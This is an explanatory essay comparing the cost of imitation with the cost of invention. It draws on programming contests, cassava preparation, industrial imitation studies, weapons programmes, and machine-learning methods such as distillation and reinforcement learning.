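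These figures imply that tweaks produced about 60 per cent of the total improvement and leaps about 40 per cent, and that the average leap, counting failures, gained somewhat more than the average tweak. Leaps probably took much longer to write, though. A failed leap took up its author's time but did not harm the others, who could still copy the leading entry. Miu and colleagues warn that a population which mostly tweaks the current leader may neglect better approaches that start out behind.

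A new entry usually drew on five or fewer recent ones, but those had drawn on others. The researchers traced each line to the entry that introduced it and found that an average entry combined code from 49 original sources. Successful entries included the work of 19 people on average. No participant had to find or study all those sources, because copying the latest version also copied their code.

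The contests also show that a guided search can still mostly fail. Only about 6 per cent of entries beat the leader, so participants were evidently poor at predicting which changes would be enough. Changing a program's characters at random, however, would nearly always break it. The entries were partly blind in Simonton's sense, because participants did not know how well they would do, but not in the biologists' sense, because participants' knowledge made useful changes much more likely.

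### Who made the improvements

*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) looked at the 1,964 people behind the entries. About 22 per cent took the lead at least once. Participants rarely took the lead if they always submitted code unlike the leader's or always submitted near-copies of it. The most successful participants copied the leader's code closely in some entries and departed from it in others.

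In the study's statistical model, a participant whose entries ranged from completely unlike the leading entry to identical to it had about 50 times the odds of taking the lead of one whose entries were all equally similar to it. This figure probably exaggerates the benefit of flexibility, because the model does not adjust for the number of entries. Leading participants submitted ten times as many entries on average, and anyone who submits more has more chances both to vary and to win. The 30 per cent of participants who submitted only one entry could not show any range.

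Once a participant had taken the lead, others copied that person's entries more than their scores could explain, including entries that had not led. Some of this influence carried over to contests in which the person never took the lead. Miu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of prestige. Following a good programmer may be a sensible way to choose among hundreds of entries, but it can also keep a better solution by an unknown participant from spreading.

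### Cassava and the price of starting again

Contest participants soon learned their scores, but in ordinary life the benefits of a practice may take years to appear. The best-known example is the preparation of cassava (manioc). Bitter varieties of this root release cyanide, and people in the Amazon make them safe over several days by steps that include grating, washing and leaving the pulp to stand.

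The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the case to argue that people can pass on an effective practice without understanding it. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, the people he describes clearly do not know the causal reasons for various steps. Henrich asks what would happen if a mother dropped the steps that seemed pointless. Boiling removes the bitter taste, so she might conclude that the shorter method worked. Her family could then suffer slow cyanide poisoning years later, with nothing to connect it to the change. Someone who copies every step avoids this danger without having to test which steps matter.

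The chemistry is well established, but the evidence about invention is weak. The mother is imaginary, and nobody recorded how Amazonian people arrived at their methods or how many were poisoned in the process. Henrich also points to Africa, where Portuguese traders introduced cassava without the Amazonian techniques and where cyanide poisoning still occurs. But many African communities worked out effective methods of their own, such as soaking and fermenting the roots. Some modern outbreaks happened because people who were hungry or saw the chance of a quick sale shortened a process they already knew. The case shows how reinvention could cause harm when feedback is slow, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much.

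It also leaves open how a practice improves if its users can't see what it does. Simulations in *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* (Walker, Segovia Martín and colleagues, 2021) suggest that blind copying is not enough. Agents chose among 100 behaviours over 200 rounds, sometimes according to payoff and otherwise by a fixed habit. Populations improved only if payoffs influenced at least some choices, though the agents didn't need to know why a behaviour had a high payoff. When agents chose by habit, keeping their own behaviour worked better than copying someone at random, which sometimes replaced a good behaviour with a worse one. With cassava, presumably either somebody noticed that certain families or villages stayed healthier, or the healthier groups grew and others followed their customs.

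On this evidence, people's search is guided a good deal when they can see results and know something about the problem, as the programmers did. It is closer to blind when effects are slow or have many causes. Copying also saves the most in those cases, because a learner can adopt a complete practice without repeating the trials that shaped it or knowing their results.

The saving lasts only while conditions stay similar. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that someone who has learned a technique without the reasons for it may be unable to adapt it when the materials or the environment change. For example, a cook who has copied a method for preparing cassava and moves to a region where the cassava is more poisonous may not know that the pulp now has to stand for longer. She may have to discover the purpose of the method herself.

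## What makes a technology cheap or expensive to imitate

A cook learning to prepare cassava can watch every step, but a firm copying a rival's product usually has only the product and must work out how the rival made it. Copying a product can cost anywhere from less than a hundredth of what it cost to invent to more than the invention did.

### Forty-eight products

In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of what firms spend on imitating one another. They collected figures for 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States.

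Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the measured cost of imitation included everything an imitator spent before its version went on sale: applied research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of production and marketing. If the original had a patent, the measure also included the cost of inventing a way around it.

On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as innovation and took about 70 per cent as long, but the cost varied widely between products. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent as much as innovation. For about one product in seven, it cost at least as much. These copies were no better than the originals. Often the innovator's rivals lacked its experience with similar products and could not get that knowledge from a patent.

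Competitors had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on the innovating firm's estimate of what a copy would cost. Mansfield considered these estimates reliable, although a firm may well overestimate how hard its own work is to copy.

A ratio of two thirds doesn't mean that imitators had to repeat two thirds of the research. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, shows how 100 firms divided the cost of new products they introduced in 1985:

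| Stage | American firms | Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Applied research | 18% | 14% |
| Product specifications | 8% | 7% |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 17% | 16% |
| Tooling, equipment and facilities | 23% | 44% |
| Starting production | 17% | 10% |
| Starting marketing | 17% | 8% |

The last three stages made up 57 per cent of the American firms' costs, and an imitator with the same costs would have to pay for these stages even if it were given a finished design for free. If it avoided all the applied research, all the work on specifications and half the work on prototypes, but paid as much as the innovator for everything else, it would spend about 65 per cent of what the innovator spent. This matches the 1981 average partly by luck, since the figures come from different firms and years.

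### Patents and a wider survey

Patents usually raised the cost of imitation only modestly, by a median of 11 per cent according to the firms' estimates. The median was about 30 per cent for prescription drugs, 10 per cent for chemicals and 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that the increase was below 20 per cent for 23 of 33 products, but that the patent at least doubled the cost for six. Competitors imitated about 60 per cent of the patented products within four years.

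Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, covered far more of the economy. They surveyed 650 research managers in 130 industries. One question asked how much a competitor would have to spend to duplicate an innovation well enough to affect the market, as a percentage of the innovator's research and development costs. The table shows how many industries had their median answer in each range:

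| Type of new product | Up to 50% | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100%, or impossible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 5 | 17 | 63 | 42 |
| Major, unpatented | 18 | 58 | 40 | 11 |
| Typical, patented | 20 | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| Typical, unpatented | 67 | 40 | 15 | 5 |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Mansfield's because they exclude the innovator's factory and marketing costs. They are also based on managers' impressions of typical cases, not on company accounts. Managers in the same industry disagreed so much that the survey can't reliably rank industries by the cost of copying, but it does support the general pattern that major innovations and patented ones cost more to copy.

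The survey also agrees with Mansfield that patents matter most for drugs, where they raised the cost of copying by about 40 percentage points. Levin and colleagues cite Mansfield's estimate for chemicals as 20 points, but his own account puts it at about 10 per cent. They explain that chemical patents are strong because a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical. It is much harder to tell whether parts of two complicated machines do the same work in substantially the same way.

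A patent can make copying cheaper because the inventor has to publish a description of the invention. The firms in Mansfield's study thought patents would have made two of their unpatented products cheaper to copy, because they had been able to keep the essential details secret.

Secrecy works better for production processes than for products, since customers can buy a product and take it apart. On a scale from 1 to 7, managers rated reverse engineering 4.8 for learning about a rival's new products and 4.1 for learning about its processes. Some products are hard to copy even without effective patents or secrecy. Levin and colleagues found very high copying costs for guided missiles, welding apparatus and several other kinds of machinery, and suggest that complexity makes them expensive to reverse engineer.

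### Two kinds of drug

Copying is very cheap when the copier can learn how to make the product by examining it and can avoid most of the inventor's other costs. Generic drugs meet both conditions. The active ingredient of most pills is a small molecule, and a chemist can determine its structure and usually reproduce it.

Testing whether a new drug is safe and effective costs far more than making the molecule. Since 1984, American law has let makers of generics rely on the original clinical trials. They mainly have to show that their version delivers the same amount of the same ingredient to the bloodstream at the same rate. Before then, a firm that copied a recent drug often had to run its own trials, so the drugs in Mansfield's sample are a poor guide to the cost of developing a generic today.

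Biological drugs, such as antibodies, are much harder to copy. They are large proteins that living cells make. A laboratory can determine the order of a protein's building blocks, but the protein's folding and attached sugars also depend on the cells and how they are grown. The original manufacturer keeps these details secret, so a firm that wants to sell a close copy, called a biosimilar, has to develop its own cells and process and then show that the result is similar enough.

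The estimates for copies below come from a 2009 US Federal Trade Commission report, and the range for new drugs comes from a 2021 Congressional Budget Office report. The last column assumes that a new drug costs between $1 billion and $2 billion.

| | Cost of development | Time | Share of a new drug's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic small-molecule drug | $1–5 million | 3–5 years | 0.05–0.5% |
| Biosimilar | $100–200 million | 8–10 years | 5–20% |
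| New drug | under $1 billion to over $2 billion | often more than 10 years | 100% |

The true percentages are probably somewhat higher, because the figures for new drugs include failed projects and the cost of tying up money for years, and the estimates for copies are in older dollars. But correcting for these differences is unlikely to close a gap this large. Copying saves much less time than money, especially for biosimilars.

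A biosimilar's cost depends partly on what regulators require. In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that many developers no longer need to run a clinical trial comparing their product's effectiveness with the original's. According to the agency, such trials take one to three years and cost $24 million on average, and laboratory comparisons can be more sensitive to differences. Better ways of checking a copy can therefore make it cheaper to develop, even if the original manufacturer reveals nothing more.

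### What the instructions leave out

Copying can also fail even when the inventor has published a description. In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in 1970, and journals had described it. None of the laboratories Collins studied got one working from written information alone. The successful ones had all been in contact with people who had built a working laser, though some laboratories that had such contact still failed.

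A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them, and this laser could fail if certain wires were too long. Some people who had built working lasers had kept the wires short without realising that it mattered, so they could not have warned others.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. It is hard to copy because the copier has to work alongside someone who has it or rediscover it by trial and error. Some of it can be written down later. For example, once someone notices that a device works only if its wires are short, others can learn this from one sentence in a manual.

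A technology can become cheaper to copy as it ages, even if the product itself does not change. Gilli and Gilli (2019) describe how this happened in manufacturing in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, an article mainly about weapons. Engineers studied what skilled workers did and divided it into simple tasks for the assembly line. The Ford Motor Company let publications print any detail of its methods, and other industries adopted them.

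### What the copier already knows

The same manual is more useful to an experienced engineer than to a beginner. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge its "absorptive capacity". They argued that firms develop it largely through their own research, so doing research helps them copy as well as invent.

The survey by Levin and colleagues fits this view. Managers rated independent research as the best way to learn about a rival's new products, slightly ahead of reverse engineering and well ahead of reading patents. In the median industry, they thought only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation.

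How cheap copying looks depends on whether the cost of acquiring the ability to copy is included. Suppose an experienced firm spends $40 million inventing a pump. A newcomer could copy it for $10 million, but would first need to spend $30 million on a laboratory and trained staff. If it copies only this pump, the ratio of imitation cost to invention cost is 1. If it uses the same laboratory and staff to copy six such pumps, each costs $15 million on average and the ratio falls to 0.375. A study of only experienced imitators, which already have laboratories and staff, would find a ratio of 0.25.

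The cost of imitation also depends on how a firm uses outside technology. Mansfield compared 30 Japanese firms with 30 American firms of similar size in the same industries. The Japanese firms spent about 50 per cent less money and 25 per cent less time on products based on outside technology than on products based on their own. The American firms saved almost nothing. When both groups used their own technology, their costs and development times did not differ significantly.

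The American firms saved time and money while developing products from outside technology, but lost those savings when they brought the products to market, partly through heavy spending on marketing. Japanese firms were more likely to adapt the product and make it cheaper to produce. So the American result doesn't show that these firms were bad at understanding outside technology. It also doesn't contradict the 65 per cent figure in the 1981 study, which compared an imitation with the original product. Here Mansfield compared different products from the same firm, and some of the outside technology may have been licensed.

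### Copying a warship and copying a stealth fighter

Complex weapons require much tacit knowledge and prior skill, and Gilli and Gilli argue that this has made them much harder to imitate than they were a century ago. In 1905 the Japanese navy relied mostly on British-built warships, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were larger and faster than their British counterparts. Germany caught up with the British battleship Dreadnought about as quickly. By contrast, the F-2 fighter that Japan developed in the 1980s and 1990s was no better than the American F-16C on which it was based and cost at least twice as much to produce, even though Japan was rich and technologically advanced and had American help.

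One reason some technologies are expensive to imitate is that many parts have to work together. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. With 500 components, there are about 125,000 pairs that might interfere with each other, and with 300,000 there are 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The F-22, an American stealth fighter, also has 1.7 million lines of code, compared with 1,000 in the F-4 of 1958.

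Manufacturing also requires more precision than it used to. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business, because it could use much of what it knew from making cars. Today, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Gilli and Gilli argue that civilian factories no longer provide most of the skills that advanced weapons require.

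Stolen designs are of limited help in copying a technology. In an interview with Gady (2019), Mauro Gilli said that they may be out of date or incomplete, and may not include instructions for producing the materials. The Soviet Union, for example, obtained information about quiet American submarine propellers from a spy ring, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. It solved this problem in the early 1980s by buying better machines, which were expensive and hard to get, from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls.

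The strongest reply is that the argument may not apply to all weapons. Writing in The Diplomat (2019), the political scientist Robert Farley accepted it for very advanced systems that draw on much of a country's industry. But he pointed out that many industrialised countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, which also worry governments. A country may not need the best weapon of its kind to threaten a stronger country. Levin and colleagues found high copying costs for guided missiles, but this doesn't refute Farley's point, because they surveyed American firms competing with one another, not countries content with something simpler.

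Farley also objected that China may trail the United States in stealth technology but is ahead of everyone else (*China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology*, The Diplomat, 2019). If so, China's progress looks slow only when compared with that of the United States.

Engines were Gilli and Gilli's best evidence that money and political will are not enough to copy a technology. Mauro Gilli said in 2019 that China had worked on jet engines of this type since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. Two years later, China displayed its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese-made engines at an air show in Zhuhai, so it did eventually acquire the know-how, after decades of work.

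According to a published summary of Gilli and Gilli's article, imitation "no longer saves time or money". That would require a cost ratio of at least 1, which greater complexity alone does not imply. The engineers who invent an aircraft also have to make 300,000 components work together, and developing a new weapon now takes years or decades where it once took months. Complexity has raised the cost of both copying and inventing, so the ratio has risen only if the cost of copying has grown faster. This seems plausible for a country that must first build up its aircraft industry, but much less so for one that already makes good fighters.

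### Failures that the figures leave out

Mansfield's 48 products had all reached the market. Firms also abandon many projects, and the cost of a successful product does not normally include the money spent on abandoned ones. In a separate study of the returns from innovation, Mansfield included the cost of research that never led to a product.

Leaving out failures can bias the ratio in either direction. Suppose that a successful invention costs I and a successful copy costs K, that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, and that inventors succeed with probability p and copiers with probability q. The cost per success is then I/p for inventing and K/q for copying, so

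true ratio = (K/I) × (p/q).

Suppose an attempt to copy a technology costs 0.65 times as much as an attempt to invent it (K/I = 0.65), and half of all inventions succeed. If nine in ten copies succeed, the ratio of copying to invention costs per success is 0.36. If only a quarter of copies succeed, it is 1.3.

Copiers of commercial products probably fail less often than inventors, because they can wait to see which products work and sell. A survey that counts only successful products would therefore tend to understate the advantage of copying. The difference in failure rates is large in drug development. The Congressional Budget Office reports that about 12 per cent of drugs entering clinical trials win approval, whereas a generic manufacturer starts with an approved drug. For the TEA laser the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because a survey of finished lasers would have missed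 every laboratory that followed the published description and never got its laser to work.

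## Copying and inventing in machine learning

The laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser from its published description failed because the description left something out. An AI model, by contrast, is stored in computer files, which can be copied exactly. It consists of a program and a long list of numbers, called weights, that developers adjust during training. Anyone who copies both gets all of the model's abilities.

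Developers who want to match another company's model usually don't have its weights. They can train their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. They can also rebuild it from whatever the company has published, or discover the same ability again by trial and error. The table lists the routes roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Route | What the developer starts with | Remaining work |
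|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The file | Downloading and running it |
| Distillation | The other model's outputs and a base model | Training on the outputs |
| Rebuilding from hints | News of the result and an outline of the method | Working out the details, then a full training run |
| Trial and error | A base model and a way to score attempts | Making and scoring millions of attempts |

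DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows how much the resources needed to train, copy and run a model can differ. The model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), teaching it to reason took 147,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one of the chips used for AI), worth $294,000 at rental prices. Training the base model had already taken about 2.8 million GPU hours, according to an earlier report from the company. The weights are free to download and take up about 700 gigabytes, so copying them at one gigabit per second takes about an hour and a half. Running the copy soon costs more than downloading it, since DeepSeek's example uses 16 GPUs.

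*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives two examples of developers rebuilding a system from hints. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but came fairly close to matching it within seven months. Their program scored about 80 per cent on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and used about half as much computing. Several developers also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but its announcement showed that the ability was within reach.

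### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and uses those probabilities to pick one. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the choices of another (the teacher).

The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers to many questions and train the student on the text. Each training step makes the teacher's tokens more probable for the student, with the largest changes where the student had assigned them low probability. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on those too. They contain more information than the text because they show which other tokens the teacher was almost as likely to produce.

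The drawback, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), is that the student practises only on text the teacher would write. If it later makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has had no practice in recovering, and errors can build up. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the answer itself and the teacher grades every token. The penalty for a token x is

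log S(x) − log T(x),

where S(x) and T(x) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give it after the same preceding text. If the student gives a token a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher only 5 per cent, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If they agree, it is zero.

In one example, the student had to work out how many whole ice cubes were left after someone put them in a hot frying pan. It treated this as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher heavily penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from everything before it.

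Reinforcement learning, the usual form of trial and error, gives much less guidance. The model writes a whole answer, and a test marks it right or wrong. DeepSeek's version generates 16 answers to each question and gives each of them the score

A = (r − m)/s,

where r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward of the 16, and s is their standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, then the right answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

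If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. When each answer is right with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^16. That chance is 93 per cent if p is 15.6 per cent, the average score of R1's base model on a mathematics contest before this training. If p is one in a thousand, the chance is only 1.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning can improve an ability that a model already shows occasionally, but progress is very slow if the model almost never succeeds.

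A right-or-wrong mark contains at most one bit of information, however long the answer. The worked answers that DeepSeek collected for training averaged more than 5,000 tokens, and a teacher can grade every token. Kimura's similar limit on natural selection is one bit per generation, however long the genome.

### Copying compared with trial and error

Two reports each compare the methods on a single starting model. DeepSeek used Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. It gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 answers per step, or over five million attempts in total. It trained another copy on about 800,000 text samples, most of them worked solutions from DeepSeek's own reasoning model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison with a newer model of 8 billion weights.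 In that comparison, the student model wrote its own answers and a larger model graded them.

| | 32B, trial and error | 32B, distilled | 8B, trial and error | 8B, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
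| GPU hours | not given | not given | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than trial and error on every test, and for the 8B model it used a tenth as much computing. Both 8B versions had already been trained on text from a teacher model, which had brought their score on the mathematics contest to 55.0 per cent, so the trial-and-error version combined copying with invention.

Yang and colleagues add that only distillation increased the share of contest problems the model could solve at least once in 64 tries, which suggests that the model had learned something new. But the share rose from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent of 30 problems, a difference of one problem. The same happened on the 2025 contest.

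These comparisons also favour distillation because the teachers were larger models, which may have found strategies that a small model would never find alone. Thinking Machines Lab removed that advantage by training an 8B base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then using the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 training steps, whereas the teacher had needed 70. Each step also took less compute, so the copy needed 50 to 100 times less in total.

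That is a cost ratio of 0.01 to 0.02 for a student with the same design, starting point and final ability as the inventor. In a further test, the student almost caught up by training on a single mathematics problem, because it kept writing new attempts and the teacher graded every token. According to the lab, the student needs less computing because reinforcement learning uses most of its computing on search, passing through many intermediate strategies that the student can skip.

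These figures exclude the cost of creating the teacher. A developer that wants an ability no model has yet must search for it, so the leading companies combine searching with distillation. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports that training one model by reinforcement learning in several fields tends to damage what it learned earlier, so developers train a separate specialist in each field and distil all of them into one student. DeepSeek built its V4 model this way, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialists.

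The specialists are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model. Distillation then combines improvements that arose in separate lines, roughly as recombination does in a sexual population. A model can also teach itself if the version acting as teacher is given a hint that the student isn't. But some models that reason at length have become less accurate after learning from a teacher that had extra information.

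### What followers save

Using 10 or even 100 times less compute for one stage of training doesn't reduce the total for the whole model tenfold. If distillation had cut R1's 147,000 GPU hours of reasoning training to a tenth, the total including the base model would have fallen by about 4.5 per cent. For a larger saving, the follower also has to use a smaller base model or train it less.

Epoch AI asked how much companies could save in this broader sense. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation lets a follower get close to the leading models' general abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. The saving can be much bigger for a follower that wants only a few narrow abilities.

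The evidence is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it can account for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred the full GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56 per cent of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge.

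Smaller students lose more, as DeepSeek's results for R1 and four of its students show:

| Model | Mathematics contest | Standard mathematics test | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

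The smallest student still does well on the standard mathematics test, but its science score is not far above the 25 per cent that guessing would earn on four-option questions. Someone looking only at the mathematics test would conclude that R1 was very easy to copy.

Followers also spend money on things that distillation doesn't provide, such as their own reinforcement learning for tasks where a model has to learn from its own mistakes. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for the final training of their models, so they evidently haven't learned everything they need to know from seeing what the leaders have achieved. Leaders also benefit from published ideas, since they can read their rivals' papers.

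### When copies had the style but not the ability

Early attempts at distillation were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion weights on conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving showed no improvement over the base models, and more imitation data did not help. The models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and raters without special knowledge missed the errors.

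Imitation worked much better for one narrow task, answering factual questions. Models trained on about 6,000 such questions with ChatGPT's answers approached ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that kind. Using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of using imitation as a shortcut.

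By the time of R1, the base models were far better. DeepSeek's samples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with at most 150 million in the 2023 study, and for the reasoning problems DeepSeek kept only answers it had judged correct. The samples also included written-out reasoning, which is closer to a recipe, while a student model that sees only a finished answer is like the potter with somebody else's bowl.

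The 2023 results therefore fit the later ones better than the 2023 paper's title suggests. R1's student models improved most in mathematics and programming, which made up three quarters of their training samples. They also started from strong base models. The 2023 paper's warning about human raters still applies, because an imitation can sound like the original long before it is as accurate.

### Copying without permission

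Distillation has led to commercial disputes as it has become more useful. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of training on the outputs of its model Claude. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, distinguishes authorised from "adversarial" distillation. Authorised distillation takes place within a company or under a licence that permits it, while adversarial distillation often breaks the original developer's terms of use.

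The group's main concern is that a student may acquire dangerous abilities but not the safeguards that came with them. An older problem is that whoever pays for a search may not be able to charge those who copy the result. A company can respond by reserving its best model for itself or selected customers, which would leave followers with an older model to copy.

### Rebuilding software against a working original

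Rebuilding something takes much less work when the copier can check each part against the original. For example, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude rewrote the roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

Development of Bun began in 2021, so the copy took less than 1 per cent as many days as the original. The comparison is rough because much of the original time went into deciding what Bun should do and fixing what went wrong. Someone copying it can skip both, since the old code already contains the decisions and fixes.

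A working original also makes it possible to check which parts of a copy are correct. Suppose a program has 500 parts and each attempt to translate one is correct 90 per cent of the time. If the only test is whether the whole program works, the chance of getting every part right in one go is about 1 in 10^23. If every part has its own test, the translator can keep the parts that pass and redo the rest, as with the lock whose wheels click, and needs about 556 attempts in total.

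The tests must cover what matters, however, because a translated program can pass them all and still behave differently from the original in a situation nobody thought to test. A new program has no original to compare it with, so its developers have to decide what counts as correct before they can test anything.

### Pretraining as inheritance

Before any distillation or reinforcement learning, a language model is pretrained to predict the next token in text. If it gives the actual next token a probability p, its penalty is −log p, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. R1's base model learned this way from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 80,000 years to read that much.

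Pretraining is copying on a huge scale, mostly of finished products. A textbook gives the proof and leaves out most of the failed attempts. A model that learns to predict the textbook acquires results that took people centuries to find, and the resources it needs don't depend on how long they took. Pretraining is still an inefficient way to copy, because the model needs far more text than any human learner.

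DeepSeek-AI found that some of the web pages used to train its base model contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. To test whether R1 had found its way of reasoning by trial and error or learned it from existing examples, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba had released the month before o1 appeared. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary version. It therefore improved without training on the output of any reasoning model, although it had been trained on mathematics written by people.

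A model's earlier training also determines how well it can search. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller general models, but they did not improve meaningfully on contest problems because their longer answers became repetitive. Larger models improved a great deal. Qwen2-Math-7B was also small but did improve, probably because of its specialised mathematical training. A model that has learned enough to be right occasionally gives trial and error some correct answers to select.

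### Searches that start from copied knowledge

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines inherited knowledge with selection more directly. A user supplies a program to improve and a second program to score it. A language model reads some of the best versions so far and proposes changes, the scoring program tests the results, and the system keeps promising versions as starting points for the next round. As in the MathWorks contests, knowledge of code makes useful changes more likely, but many changes still fail.

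In one result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers using 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The obvious method takes 64, and applying a method that the German mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 reduces this to 49. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaEvolve's results got worse without repeated selection, and also when only a smaller language model proposed changes.

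A search can do without human examples when each trial takes few resources and scoring is exact. The classic case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, gave it the rules but no human games. It played 4.9 million games in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

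The researchers also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than the self-taught player did but was worse at winning, and the self-taught player overtook it within a day. The imitator could learn only from games people had played, and people had overlooked some good strategies.

Self-play also lets a beginner win some games from the start. Two equally weak players each win about half the time, whereas a beginner who plays only champions never wins and learns little from the results. Few other problems offer early successes so readily. A drug developer can't run millions of clinical trials in three days, and a random string of symbols is almost never a proof. In such cases, inherited knowledge makes the search feasible.

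### Whether models trained by imitation can invent

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) that language models pass on knowledge without adding to it. They compare the models to writing, printing and libraries, which give people access to what others have found out. They say discovery requires testing ideas against the world, as even small children do.

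In one of the paper's experiments, people and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which people associate with drawing, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, but several of the models chose it much less often. The word "yet" in the paper's subtitle leaves open the possibility that models could do better.

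The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that such models only transmit existing knowledge. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. The model had no existing proof to copy, so this was an invention in the ordinary sense.

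The model drew on mathematics that people had written, but human mathematicians do the same. A narrower version of Gopnik's argument still holds, which is that learning to predict text may not be enough by itself for invention. Reasoning models also learn from the results of their own attempts, and in mathematics those attempts can be checked unusually exactly. A proof is therefore weak evidence about how well a model would invent in a field where the only test is a slow experiment.

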